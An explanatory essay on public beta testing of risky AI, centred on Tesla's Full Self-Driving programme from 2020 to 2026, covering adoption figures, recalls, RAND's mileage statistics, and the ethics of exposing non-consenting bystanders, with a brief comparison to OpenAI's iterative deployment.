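# Public Beta Tests of Risky AI: Volunteer Testers and the Bystanders Who Did Not Agree

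## How a public beta of risky AI works

In a public beta, a company releases unfinished software to customers and learns from the results as they use it in the real world. Software companies have done this for decades. Many betas begin with early access, a stage open only to people who apply or are invited. Enthusiast testers are the customers who choose to use the unfinished feature, and they often pay for it.

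A crash in a beta photo app mostly affects the person who installed it, who might lose an afternoon's editing but can go back to the old version. Software that drives a car can injure someone who never installed it, such as a cyclist at a junction who saw no warning screen, had no chance to decline, and may not know that the approaching car is running a beta. Bystanders are people who are exposed to the system's mistakes but have not agreed to take part, including other drivers, pedestrians, residents, and people whom an AI program contacts. Someone testing a photo app only has to notice a bug and perhaps report it, but a customer testing driving software is also the main safeguard, and has to notice a bug within a second or two and stop it from hurting anyone.

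Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is the longest-running and best-documented case. It steers, brakes and accelerates a customer's car towards a destination the driver picks, on city streets as well as highways. Tesla called it "Beta" until 2024 and has since called it "Supervised".

### Levels of automation

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must always watch the road and remains responsible. FSD in customers' cars has been a Level 2 feature from the start. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), a filing with the federal safety regulator, that the driver "must constantly supervise the feature and intervene" as needed. When the driver switches the system off or overrides it, that is a takeover, which engineers usually call a disengagement.

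At Level 3 and above, the system drives without constant human supervision while it is engaged. A Level 3 car may still signal the human to take over, so someone has to stay available. A Level 4 car needs no human backup, but it can drive itself only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car would be able to drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

These levels describe who must watch, and they are a poor guide to how well the car drives. A Tesla can cross a city without the owner taking over and still be at Level 2, because Tesla still requires the owner to watch.

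### Tesla's programme, 2020 to 2026

Tesla sent the first version of its self-driving beta to cars by wireless download on 20 October 2020, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, described the recipients as "expert and careful drivers". Tesla warned them on the touchscreen that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Musk promised an "extremely slow and cautious" rollout but also a wide release by the end of that year, which were hard to reconcile. The wide release took two more years.

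According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla told California officials in November 2020 that this first version could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or large uncontrolled intersections, among other things. The driver had to handle all of these.

In its first months, the pilot was largely a trial by Tesla employees on public roads. The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To “Remain Largely Unchanged”* quotes a letter of December 2020 in which Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it had just added 88 participants, 25 of them from outside the company. Tesla had phoned each outsider to explain what the car would do and the driver's responsibilities. In a memo on a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021, California DMV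 (2021) recorded 824 vehicles in the pilot, 753 belonging to employees and 71 to other people. Together they had driven a little over 153,000 miles.

That began to change the same month. Tesla planned to double the group to about 1,600, taking referrals from existing testers and vetting newcomers through insurance telematics, the driving data insurers use to judge risk. Tesla had previously called each participant, but it told the DMV that it was now preparing an explanatory video.

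In September 2021 Tesla opened applications more widely. An owner pressed a button in the car to send Tesla the past 30 days of driving behaviour, then drove under a "Safety Score" for at least seven days (Jalopnik, *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*). The score was out of 100 and was based on a formula for predicting collisions. Musk announced that about 1,000 owners with a score of 100 would get the software from 8 October, and that Tesla would extend access to owners scoring 99 and below if the first days went well, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021). The rule kept reckless drivers out at first, so the early results came from unusually careful ones.

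The beta then grew very fast, and for two of the dates a recall filing gives a figure to compare with Tesla's publicity. (A recall is a formal duty to fix a safety defect after sale, and a software update can satisfy it.) Tesla's *Q4 and FY2021 Update*, from January 2022, put the beta at "nearly 60,000 vehicles", up from a couple of thousand in the third quarter of 2021. Tesla counted 53,822 in the recall report it filed on 27 January. The lower number is probably more accurate, since Tesla drew it from its records of which car had which software.

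By 30 September 2022, Tesla had said at a company event that the beta had about 160,000 customers in the United States and Canada, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Expand FSD Beta Program Globally By Year's End* (2022). In November 2022, it dropped the entry test and opened the beta to every North American customer who had bought FSD. InsideEVs later quoted a company total of about 400,000. In its February 2023 recall report, Tesla counted 362,758 vehicles with the beta installed or about to be installed. This figure is lower at least partly because an American recall excludes Canadian cars.

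Buyers had paid for FSD years before they received it in the wide release. In its *TSLA Q4 2022 Update*, Tesla said it expected to book nearly $1 billion more of that money as revenue as it delivered further updates.

Tesla dropped the word "Beta" from the name of its driving feature in April 2024. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* places the change after November 2023, when the department accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla also replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In October 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the American name.

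Miles driven are a better guide to how much people used the software than head counts, which measure who could use it. According to Teslarati (2026), a Tesla news site, customers drove roughly 6 million miles with FSD in 2021 and 80 million the year after. The yearly total reached 670 million in 2023, more than tripled to 2.25 billion in 2024, and then climbed to 4.25 billion in 2025. By May 2026 the running total was 10.1 billion, nearly 3.8 billion of it on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). All of these numbers come from Tesla, and no outside body has a count to check them against, but they are consistent with each other. The yearly figures add up to about 7.3 billion miles by the end of 2025, and the daily rate then roughly doubled, from 14 million miles in January to 29 million in late April, according to Electrek's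 *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At that pace, the total would reach 10 billion around the start of May.

By the same figures, customers drove more than 90% of those miles after the end of 2023. Most of the experience Tesla has gathered from customers therefore dates from after it stopped calling the product a beta.

Tesla has kept the early-access stage under the new name. When it opened a robotaxi service (taxis with nobody in the driver's seat) in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it admitted only invited riders at first. It also started with a limited group of owners when it launched in South Korea in November 2025 and when it released "version 14 Lite", a reduced edition for cars with an older computer, in June 2026. In Europe and China it has needed official approval before release. Customers everywhere still have to watch the road in their own cars. Lambert (2026) reported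 in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year.

### From the car to the maker and back

The maker wants the data that this driving produces. An owner switches on FSD, and sooner or later the car does something wrong and the owner takes over. Tesla told the California DMV that it tracks failures and deactivations, collects the video footage, and labels and sorts each event so that engineers can improve the software. Testers could also send feedback by email or letter. The labelling matters because a takeover alone doesn't show whether the driver prevented a crash or was just nervous.

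Engineers then use the labelled material to train FSD's neural networks, programs they adjust by running them on large numbers of examples. Tesla also drew examples from cars outside the beta. Slashdot's *Tesla Now Has 160,000 Customers Running Its Full Self Driving Beta* (2022), a reposted news report, describes video from a fleet of over a million camera-equipped vehicles, along with a simulator. Once Tesla's staff have tried a new version on the road, the company sends it out over the air. Tesla released seven updates in the last quarter of 2021, roughly one a fortnight.

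One weekend in October 2021 shows how quickly the loop can turn. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) the company set out the sequence:

- Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent a new version to its early-access testers.
- On Sunday morning customers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off the warning and emergency-braking functions, went back to an older version, or both.
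- By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault. Two chips in the car could lose contact when one of them woke from a low-power state, and the vision software then misjudged the speed of other vehicles.
- On Monday morning, after a night of testing, Tesla began sending out the repair.

The fault affected 11,728 cars, and 39 customer reports arrived in two days. Tesla knew of no crashes. This is about as well as the cycle of customer reports and fixes can work, and Tesla only had to repair ordinary code, which is faster than retraining a network. But Tesla's checks before release had missed the fault, and customers found it within a morning because their cars braked for no reason in traffic. Tesla said the danger was a collision from the vehicle behind.

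The loop is much worse at catching behaviour that testers do not mind. From the first release in October 2020, FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the owner had enabled the option and the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla had received no field reports about it by January 2022. It agreed to disable the function that month, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Owners who had chosen rolling stops had little reason to complain about them, and the other people at the intersection had no direct channel for reporting them to Tesla.

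In an October 2021 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) cited reports that testers had signed non-disclosure agreements limiting what they could share about the feature's faults. The agency relies on consumer complaints to find defects, so it called any agreement that might discourage them "unacceptable" and ordered Tesla to hand over the agreements.

### Employed test drivers

A developer can instead hire paid test drivers, also called safety drivers, train them on the system's known weaknesses, and decide where and for how long they drive. It can dismiss a driver who looks at a phone. When customers do the testing, the developer can show them a warning screen, monitor them to some extent and withdraw the feature, but the customers decide where and when to test, and whether to do so when tired.

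Tesla also uses employees as testers. It told the California DMV that its Autopilot team tests and drives the cars every day before updates reach customers. The public beta adds far more driving than Tesla could easily hire people to do. Customers were driving about 28.8 million miles a day in May 2026, according to Tesla North. Assuming a reasonable average of 30 miles an hour, that is 960,000 hours of driving a day, the equivalent of 120,000 test drivers working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Tesla doesn't pay its customers for this driving. When the beta began, they paid $8,000 for the package, and Musk was about to raise the price to $10,000.

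Legal status differs too. California collects reports of disengagements from companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads. Tesla reported none for 2020, saying it had not tested any vehicles there in autonomous mode, according to The Deep Dive. This was consistent with the state's definition, which does not count a Level 2 feature as autonomous. But it also meant that takeovers in the FSD pilot did not appear in the yearly reports that the public could use to follow other developers' tests.

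Employing trained test drivers does not eliminate the danger. One of Uber's autonomous test cars killed a pedestrian while a trained safety driver was behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020, a month before Tesla's beta began. Axios mentioned the case because it showed that even trained people get distracted. The same article quoted Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that called using untrained consumers to validate such software "dangerous". Its members include companies developing autonomous vehicles, so it had a commercial interest as well as a safety argument.

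### AI agents, and three views of the practice

The second group of cases involves AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages or using websites, on a user's behalf. Companies often release agents as "previews" to paying subscribers or people on a waiting list, and use what they learn to improve them. The user is supposed to supervise the agent, much as the driver is supposed to supervise the car. The bystander may be someone who receives a mistaken email, or a business whose booking system the agent fills with errors. The agent is more likely to harm someone's finances, data or reputation than to injure them, and the person affected may never find out that software caused the harm.

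There are roughly three views of such releases. Supporters, including Tesla, consider them justified because willing customers who know the risks provide the experience that will make the technology safer for everyone. Critics consider them experiments on people who never agreed to take part and for whom the tester cannot consent. Others would accept them only if a public authority first examined the system and approved its release on behalf of the people who cannot be asked individually.

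## The case for testing with willing customers

Elon Musk has argued for a decade that early release is a moral duty. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) explained why Tesla was already selling Autopilot, its older and simpler driver-assistance system. He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or of lawsuits. By 2022 he was arguing that any developer who believes automation will prevent injuries and deaths has "a moral obligation to deploy it", even if lawsuits and blame follow (Washington Post, quoted in Common Dreams).

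Tesla made the same case in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), calling it "morally indefensible" not to offer its systems to more people. According to Electrek (2026), Musk wrote in April 2026 that even when Tesla makes driving ten times safer and saves 90% of the million people who die on the roads each year, it will "still get sued for the 10% who did die".

Some Tesla owners agree. In The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Appetite for Destruction* (2023), Dave Key, a former software entrepreneur, recalls that in 2018 his Tesla was on Autopilot when it hit a parked police SUV while he was looking at a hillside trail. He has since bought three more Teslas and paid extra for FSD. Key compared such crashes to the rare injuries from coronavirus vaccines, which prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths, and said that slowing the beta would cost lives. His comparison of totals is fair,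 but regulators authorised the vaccines after trials on volunteers, and the side effects fell mostly on people who had chosen the injection.

The newspaper also asked Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian philosopher, whether Musk was right that delaying autonomous vehicles is unethical. Singer saw some merit in the argument, provided that Musk was "right about the facts". Musk's rule is looser, because it applies as soon as the developer *believes* the product saves lives, and the developer has a financial stake in the answer. Singer himself warned that people can do utilitarian sums "in ways that suit their purposes". Electrek objected that Tesla had never released data that would support the 2026 claim.

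### Finding rare failures

Supporters argue that only a large fleet will encounter the rare situations that the software can't handle. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year. If a fault appears once in ten million miles, that fleet will encounter it about twice a year. Tesla's customers were driving 28.8 million miles a day in May 2026, and at that rate they would encounter it nearly three times a day.

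David Alford, a Fresno, California, resident and engineer at a software company, told The New York Times that his car kept running a red left-turn arrow at one junction when the light for traffic going straight was green. He reported the fault to Tesla for two years and posted a video of it. When he took the reporter there in autumn 2022, with a software version he had just received, the car stopped at the line. "They fixed it!" he said. On the way home, the same version stopped the car across a traffic lane when another car was about three seconds from hitting the driver's door, and Alford had to accelerate out of the way. Reporting the fault did work, but the fix took two years, and until then oncoming drivers at that junction relied on Alford to brake.

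The software has clearly improved a great deal since then. MotorTrend, a car magazine that had been one of FSD's loudest critics, gave the system its 2026 award for driver assistance and called version 14 a dramatic leap, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wins MotorTrend’s Best Driver Assistance Award* (2026). An owner writing in CleanTechnica (2026), a harsh critic of Musk, found version 14 "amazing" compared with version 12. He said that most of the time it was like handing the car to a professional driver, though he had spent most of his three months with it near a small town in Wisconsin. Electrek's reviewer also noted progress but described some odd behaviour. About half the time after overtaking, the car signalled, drifted right and then returned to the left lane for no visible reason.

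These reviews are decent evidence about ordinary driving. They can't reveal much about deaths, which are too rare for any reviewer to observe.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

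Call the death rate per mile r. The chance of driving n miles with no death is (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident, we need enough miles that cars with death rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without killing anyone. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The 100 test cars would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, and that distance is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the test fleet. They concluded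 that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

Earlier estimates of testing time did not account for customers doing the driving. At their May 2026 pace, Tesla's customers drive 275 million miles in under ten days and 11 billion in about 13 months. They have now driven more than 10 billion miles in total, well above the 6 billion that Musk in 2016 expected regulators to require.

There are now enough miles, and the dispute is about whether they are comparable with ordinary driving. At the 2013 death rate, 10 billion miles of human driving would produce about 109 deaths, and a system ten times safer would produce about 11. That difference would be easy to detect if the two sets of miles were alike.

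Kalra and Paddock wrote about fully autonomous cars, while FSD's record benefits from human drivers taking over to prevent crashes. Owners also choose when to switch FSD on. The human benchmark includes motorcycles and old cars, and it changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Supporters can answer part of this by pointing out that nearly 3.8 billion of the FSD miles were on city streets, so the record doesn't consist only of easy highway driving.

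Tesla's software also keeps changing. If each version must be judged only on its own miles, one that the whole fleet uses for two weeks can still pass the 275-million-mile mark, but reaching 8.8 billion would take ten months. It seems too strict to discard all the earlier miles whenever Tesla changes a line of code, and too generous to count them all. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists by a researcher who revisited the RAND problem with colleagues, takes a middle position. It considers how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already had, and reports later work that allows for changes in the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove with this approach, and the result depends heavily on the quality of the earlier evidence. The miles therefore prove less to an outsider who has not seen Tesla's internal tests than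 they might to Tesla's own engineers.

Kalra and Paddock thought that pilot studies, which are similar to public trials, might be essential before widespread use because other tests would leave some uncertainty. But they wanted public-private partnerships in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Tesla ran its beta on public roads without such a partnership.

### The cost of delay

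More than 30,000 Americans die on the roads every year, so delaying safer technology also leads to deaths, even if nobody can identify the victims. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, both of RAND, compared letting consumers use highly automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The core of such a model is simple. In any year, automated cars save roughly

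M × s × (h − a)

lives, where M is the total miles people travel, s is the share of those miles in automated cars, h is the human death rate per mile and a is the automated one. An early release makes s grow sooner. It should also make a fall faster, because developers learn from the miles. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the documentation, Kalra and Groves explain that users also set how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, whether automation leads people to travel more, and whether older automated cars can take upgrades. They say plainly that the model does not predict any of this. It works out the consequences of what the user assumes.

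RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, self-driving cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Buyers adopt the late-release cars faster, but this never makes up for the 20-year delay. Early release saves more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, and waiting never saves more in the long term. Waiting matches early release only if the technology improves quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

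RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work. In any case, readers can check the assumptions themselves.

The result is harder to apply to a public beta. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars would already drive 10% better than people on the day of release. Tesla said its first FSD beta could not respond to road debris or emergency vehicles. Kalra also admitted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver, so a company that follows the 10% rule has to guess when its cars meet it.

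If early versions are worse than human drivers, a is larger than h and the formula gives lives lost. If the cars are 20% more deadly than people over 10 billion miles, they cause about 22 extra deaths. But if the testing also brings forward the day when every American car is 10% safer, each day gained saves about nine people, so less than three days would offset those deaths. This is why the argument appeals to people who judge a policy by the total number of lives saved. Singer partly agreed. He said that software only as safe as a human driver would be preferable if crash data made the next update safer, and compared this to experimental surgery, in which the first patients may die so that later ones live. He added that the surgeons need the patients' informed consent.

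The same arithmetic can also be an argument against early release. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt". If a backlash delayed that 10% improvement by a year, about 3,300 more people would die, many times the number that the days gained would save. The RAND report itself suggests that a "middle ground" may save the most lives, in a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

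Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is the best evidence that customers don't need to do the testing. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites Waymo's report of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and no deaths. Waymo did this with its own taxi fleet, so it came close to improving without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves found implausible. Supporters of Tesla's approach can reply that a taxi fleet protects people only where it operates, while a customer's car can go almost anywhere, so s could grow much faster. That is an advantage if the customer's car is safer.

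### The supervising driver

Tesla responds to the worry about bad early versions by saying that the software never drives alone. In its 2024 post, Tesla wrote that the driver consents, agrees to monitor the system and can switch it off at any time, while the car uses the steering wheel and a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. The software does not get tired or look at a phone, and the human can deal with unusual situations that the software handles badly, so the pair may be safer than either alone.

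How good the human driver has to be depends on how often the software would crash on its own. Suppose the software alone would crash f times per mile, and the driver catches a share c of its mistakes in time. Together they crash f × (1 − c) times per mile. Kalra and Paddock give the human rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. If the software alone would crash every 1,000 miles, the driver must catch all but one in 526 of its mistakes to match ordinary driving. If it would crash every 100,000 miles, the driver can miss nearly one in five and still match it.

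Better software lets the driver miss a larger share of its mistakes without making driving less safe, but it also gives the driver less reason to watch. If the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes, the driver and software together are safer only if the share of mistakes the driver misses grows by less than a hundredfold. Experiments are needed to find out whether drivers stay that attentive.

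Owners gave different accounts of how well they paid attention. Alford said that he never tired of studying the car and so was never tempted to tune out. Key described a "false sense of security" in which he looked away before his crash, though he considered the newer monitoring "a solved problem". Alford also knew people who used the FSD beta to drink and drive instead of calling a taxi, and one driver who had tied an ankle weight to the steering wheel. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A car that drove itself could prevent many of those, but a car that needs a sober supervisor can't be credited with that benefit.

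Philip Koopman, who has written a book on measuring the safety of autonomous vehicles, called Tesla's use of "untrained civilians as test drivers" egregious. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objected to how widely Tesla released the software. "Anybody and everybody can have it," she said (George Mason University, *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot*, 2023), and she thought it reasonable to expect more accidents as a result. Her objection applies more to the wide release than to the early one, when Tesla still selected its testers.

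Musk's own case has not always relied on the supervising driver. In 2019 he said that monitoring drivers makes sense when a system is no more reliable than a human, but does "not help much" once the system is dramatically better. Tesla can argue that the driver makes a given version safe or that the version hardly needs the driver, but it can't very well argue both.

### Learner drivers and new cars

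Kalra asked in 2017 whether automated cars should go on the road "when they're like teenage drivers" or wait until they match professionals. She left the question open. Supporters argue that society already lets learners drive, though they are worse than average and nobody asks other road users for permission, because there is no other way to get experienced drivers. A parent supervises the learner, much as an owner supervises a car on FSD. Carmakers also sell new models that may have undiscovered defects without asking bystanders for consent.

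The most obvious difference between a learner driver and test software is scale. A software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, as the one that caused false braking in October 2021 did, while a learner's bad habit affects only one. Supporters of public testing can reply that a correction reaches just as many cars. Tesla began sending out a repair for that fault within two days, whereas what one teenager learns from a near miss doesn't help other teenagers.

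New car models are a weaker comparison. According to Kalra and Paddock, engineers can test a part such as a curtain air bag in a laboratory because it is simple and they can recreate the conditions it will face. Engineers cannot recreate a whole city's traffic, so Kalra and Paddock considered extensive testing on public roads essential. Much of a new car's safety testing is therefore done before the first buyer gets it, whereas a company releases a driving beta to buyers so that they can test it. Neither comparison settles the moral question of whether people who tolerate learner drivers have also agreed to a company's experiment.

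### Gradual release of AI systems

AI companies have their own version of the case. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with them in the real world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt and put rules in place. Bystanders also find out what is coming while the systems are still fairly weak, a benefit that Tesla's argument lacks.

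By 2025 OpenAI called this "iterative deployment" and tied it to a view of how AI develops. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the language model GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress. On this newer view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

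Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed that history on X. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the cautious release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, because the company released the model in stages and shared the lessons at each step. He worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that its approach was "otherwise, just keep shipping". Musk's rule at least puts the burden on the developer, who must believe that the product reduces harm.

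Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI's post does allow for limits, though the company would decide when they applied. If the risks of a model became unacceptable, OpenAI said, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed.

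Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. OpenAI conceded part of this when it wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Tesla's fortnightly updates in 2021 fit Trager's condition fairly well, but version 14, which MotorTrend praised for its "dramatic leap", fits it less well. The bigger the improvement, the less anyone can learn about how the new version fails from miles driven on older ones.

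## The case that bystanders are experimented on without consent

The case for public testing adds up the lives it would save and cost across a whole population. Critics ask who carries the risk, and whether anyone asked them first. Their argument has four premises:

1. A company that releases a beta is systematically trying to learn from what happens.
2. The release puts people other than the customer at risk.
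3. Those people don't know about the test and can't refuse to take part.
4. Nobody may put people at risk for the sake of research without their consent, or without an accepted procedure that takes its place.

If all four hold, a company that releases a driving beta without such a procedure wrongs the people around the cars, even if the cars never hit anyone and the software later saves many lives.

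Owners had to accept long terms and conditions to join Tesla's beta. A writer at Vice, who had never signed any and would have refused, objected that "when one Tesla becomes a beta test, we are all beta testers." In Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, said that drivers may have some idea of the extra risk but that other road users "have not consented to take on this risk". William Wallace, who manages safety policy at Consumer Reports, feared that without sensible rules some companies would treat public roads as private proving grounds.

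San Francisco residents have said much the same about robotaxis. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that decided whether Cruise and Waymo could charge fares for driverless rides. One resident objected to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing on our public streets". Another predicted that if the cars ever became safe, the San Franciscans who had been put at risk would get "zero compensation". Others called themselves guinea pigs or lab rats, although Cruise had earlier told Consumer Reports that it planned to "launch with communities, not at them".

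The comments can't show how many residents felt this way. People who write to a regulator tend to have strong opinions, and Nordhoff counted themes with a program that looked for keywords. Out of 2,283 sentences, it found 25 on public engagement, the theme that includes consent, but only one praising the cars' safety, although Nordhoff quotes eight such comments. Several of those came from pedestrians and cyclists. One cyclist, whom vehicles had hit several times, felt much safer riding near driverless cars than near human drivers. Anyone who proposes to consent on bystanders' behalf has to account for this disagreement among them.

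### Research ethics on public roads

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in detail in *Mutual Benefit*. They write about companies that test autonomous vehicles, but most of their argument also applies to a customer beta. They accept that some testing has to happen on real streets. A Google test car once encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and no plausible simulation would have included her.

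The case starts from the Belmont Report, in which an American commission in the 1970s set out three ethical principles for research on human subjects.

Respect for persons means that people should enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. A passenger can agree before getting into a test car, but a company can't ask every pedestrian the car might pass.

Beneficence means minimizing harm and running only studies whose findings justify the harm. Goedicke and colleagues point out that many companies are testing at the same time, and that a dangerous junction is a hazard for all of them. A company that finds one and doesn't tell its rivals therefore makes their tests riskier than they need to be.

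Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. People who happen to be near the test cars bear the risk, while the companies get most of the knowledge. Safer roads may eventually benefit the public, but the people at risk now have to wait for them.

None of this is binding on Tesla. The Common Rule, the American regulation that puts the Belmont principles into practice, covers research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. The Department of Transportation is one of those agencies, so a university that tested driving software with the department's money could come under the rule, but a company that tests with its own money does not. Goedicke and colleagues use the rule as a source of widely accepted norms and say that it is not law for these tests.

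They also think road testing would fit the rule's definition of research, a "systematic investigation" meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Tesla might object that it is only improving its own product and that little of what it learns becomes general knowledge. This would be an awkward defence, because the public benefits even less from the test if the company keeps the results.

Under the rule, a human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through an intervention, which can include manipulating the person's surroundings. If a car on FSD tries a new way of turning across a cycle lane, films the cyclist's reaction and sends the clip to Tesla, that cyclist arguably fits the definition. A cyclist whom the car passes without saving footage fits it less well. Goedicke and colleagues leave the question open and argue that the answer makes little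 moral difference, since the test endangers both cyclists.

### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research is of limited help as a model here because its rules protect bystanders much less than they protect participants. SACHRP, the committee that advises the American health secretary on human research, found in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that the federal rules barely address people whom a study may harm but who are not its subjects. The two main exceptions are that institutions must report unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", and that their review boards must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part.

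Research is known to harm people who never enrolled in it. A volunteer in a vaccine trial, for example, can infect a partner. In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service followed men with syphilis. Beginning in 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably contracted the disease through these men.

SACHRP recommended that review boards look for risks to non-subjects and reduce them, but only where the risks exceed those of daily life. It did not call for their consent. A board may look for ways to inform the people at risk, or decide that informing them is impracticable. It should consider how likely, severe and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. A beta car that runs someone over causes severe, foreseeable and direct harm, but the likelihood is difficult to judge. Traffic is already a risk of daily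 life, so a board that followed this advice would first ask whether the beta increased that risk.

The gap in the rules became pressing in 2016, when researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with Zika to speed up work on a vaccine. Volunteers might have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. Seema Shah, the bioethicist who chaired a National Institutes of Health committee on the proposal, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for such risks, since review boards have a duty only to the subjects. The agency put the trial on hold. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) quotes a commissioned report on the proposal, which applied the standard that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them "to near-zero". Tesla could not have shown in October 2020 that its beta added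 almost no risk to ordinary traffic.

Some philosophers think that standard is too strict. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers normally need their subjects' consent because they use them as a means to knowledge. Researchers may endanger bystanders, but they don't use them. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* makes the related argument that harm to a bystander is a side effect, which is easier to justify than harm to someone used in the trial. It also argues that the permissible risk should rise with what the trial is likely to achieve.

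This reply is strong in the Zika case, because the researchers would have learned just as much if the volunteers' neighbours had all moved away. It works less well for driving software, because handling other people is most of what the software has to learn. A beta on empty streets would teach Tesla very little about pedestrians. The test endangers the person at the crossing, but the software also learns from her, so the company is to some extent using her.

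### How far the premises hold

The first premise is fairly secure for Tesla's beta. Philosophers dispute whether releasing a technology counts as an experiment. *Editors’ Overview*, an introduction to a set of papers on the subject, describes Kroes's argument that the usual scientific notion of control loses its meaning in systems made up of both people and machines. But Tesla had more control than most companies that launch a product, because it chose which customers got each version and could withdraw a version within hours.

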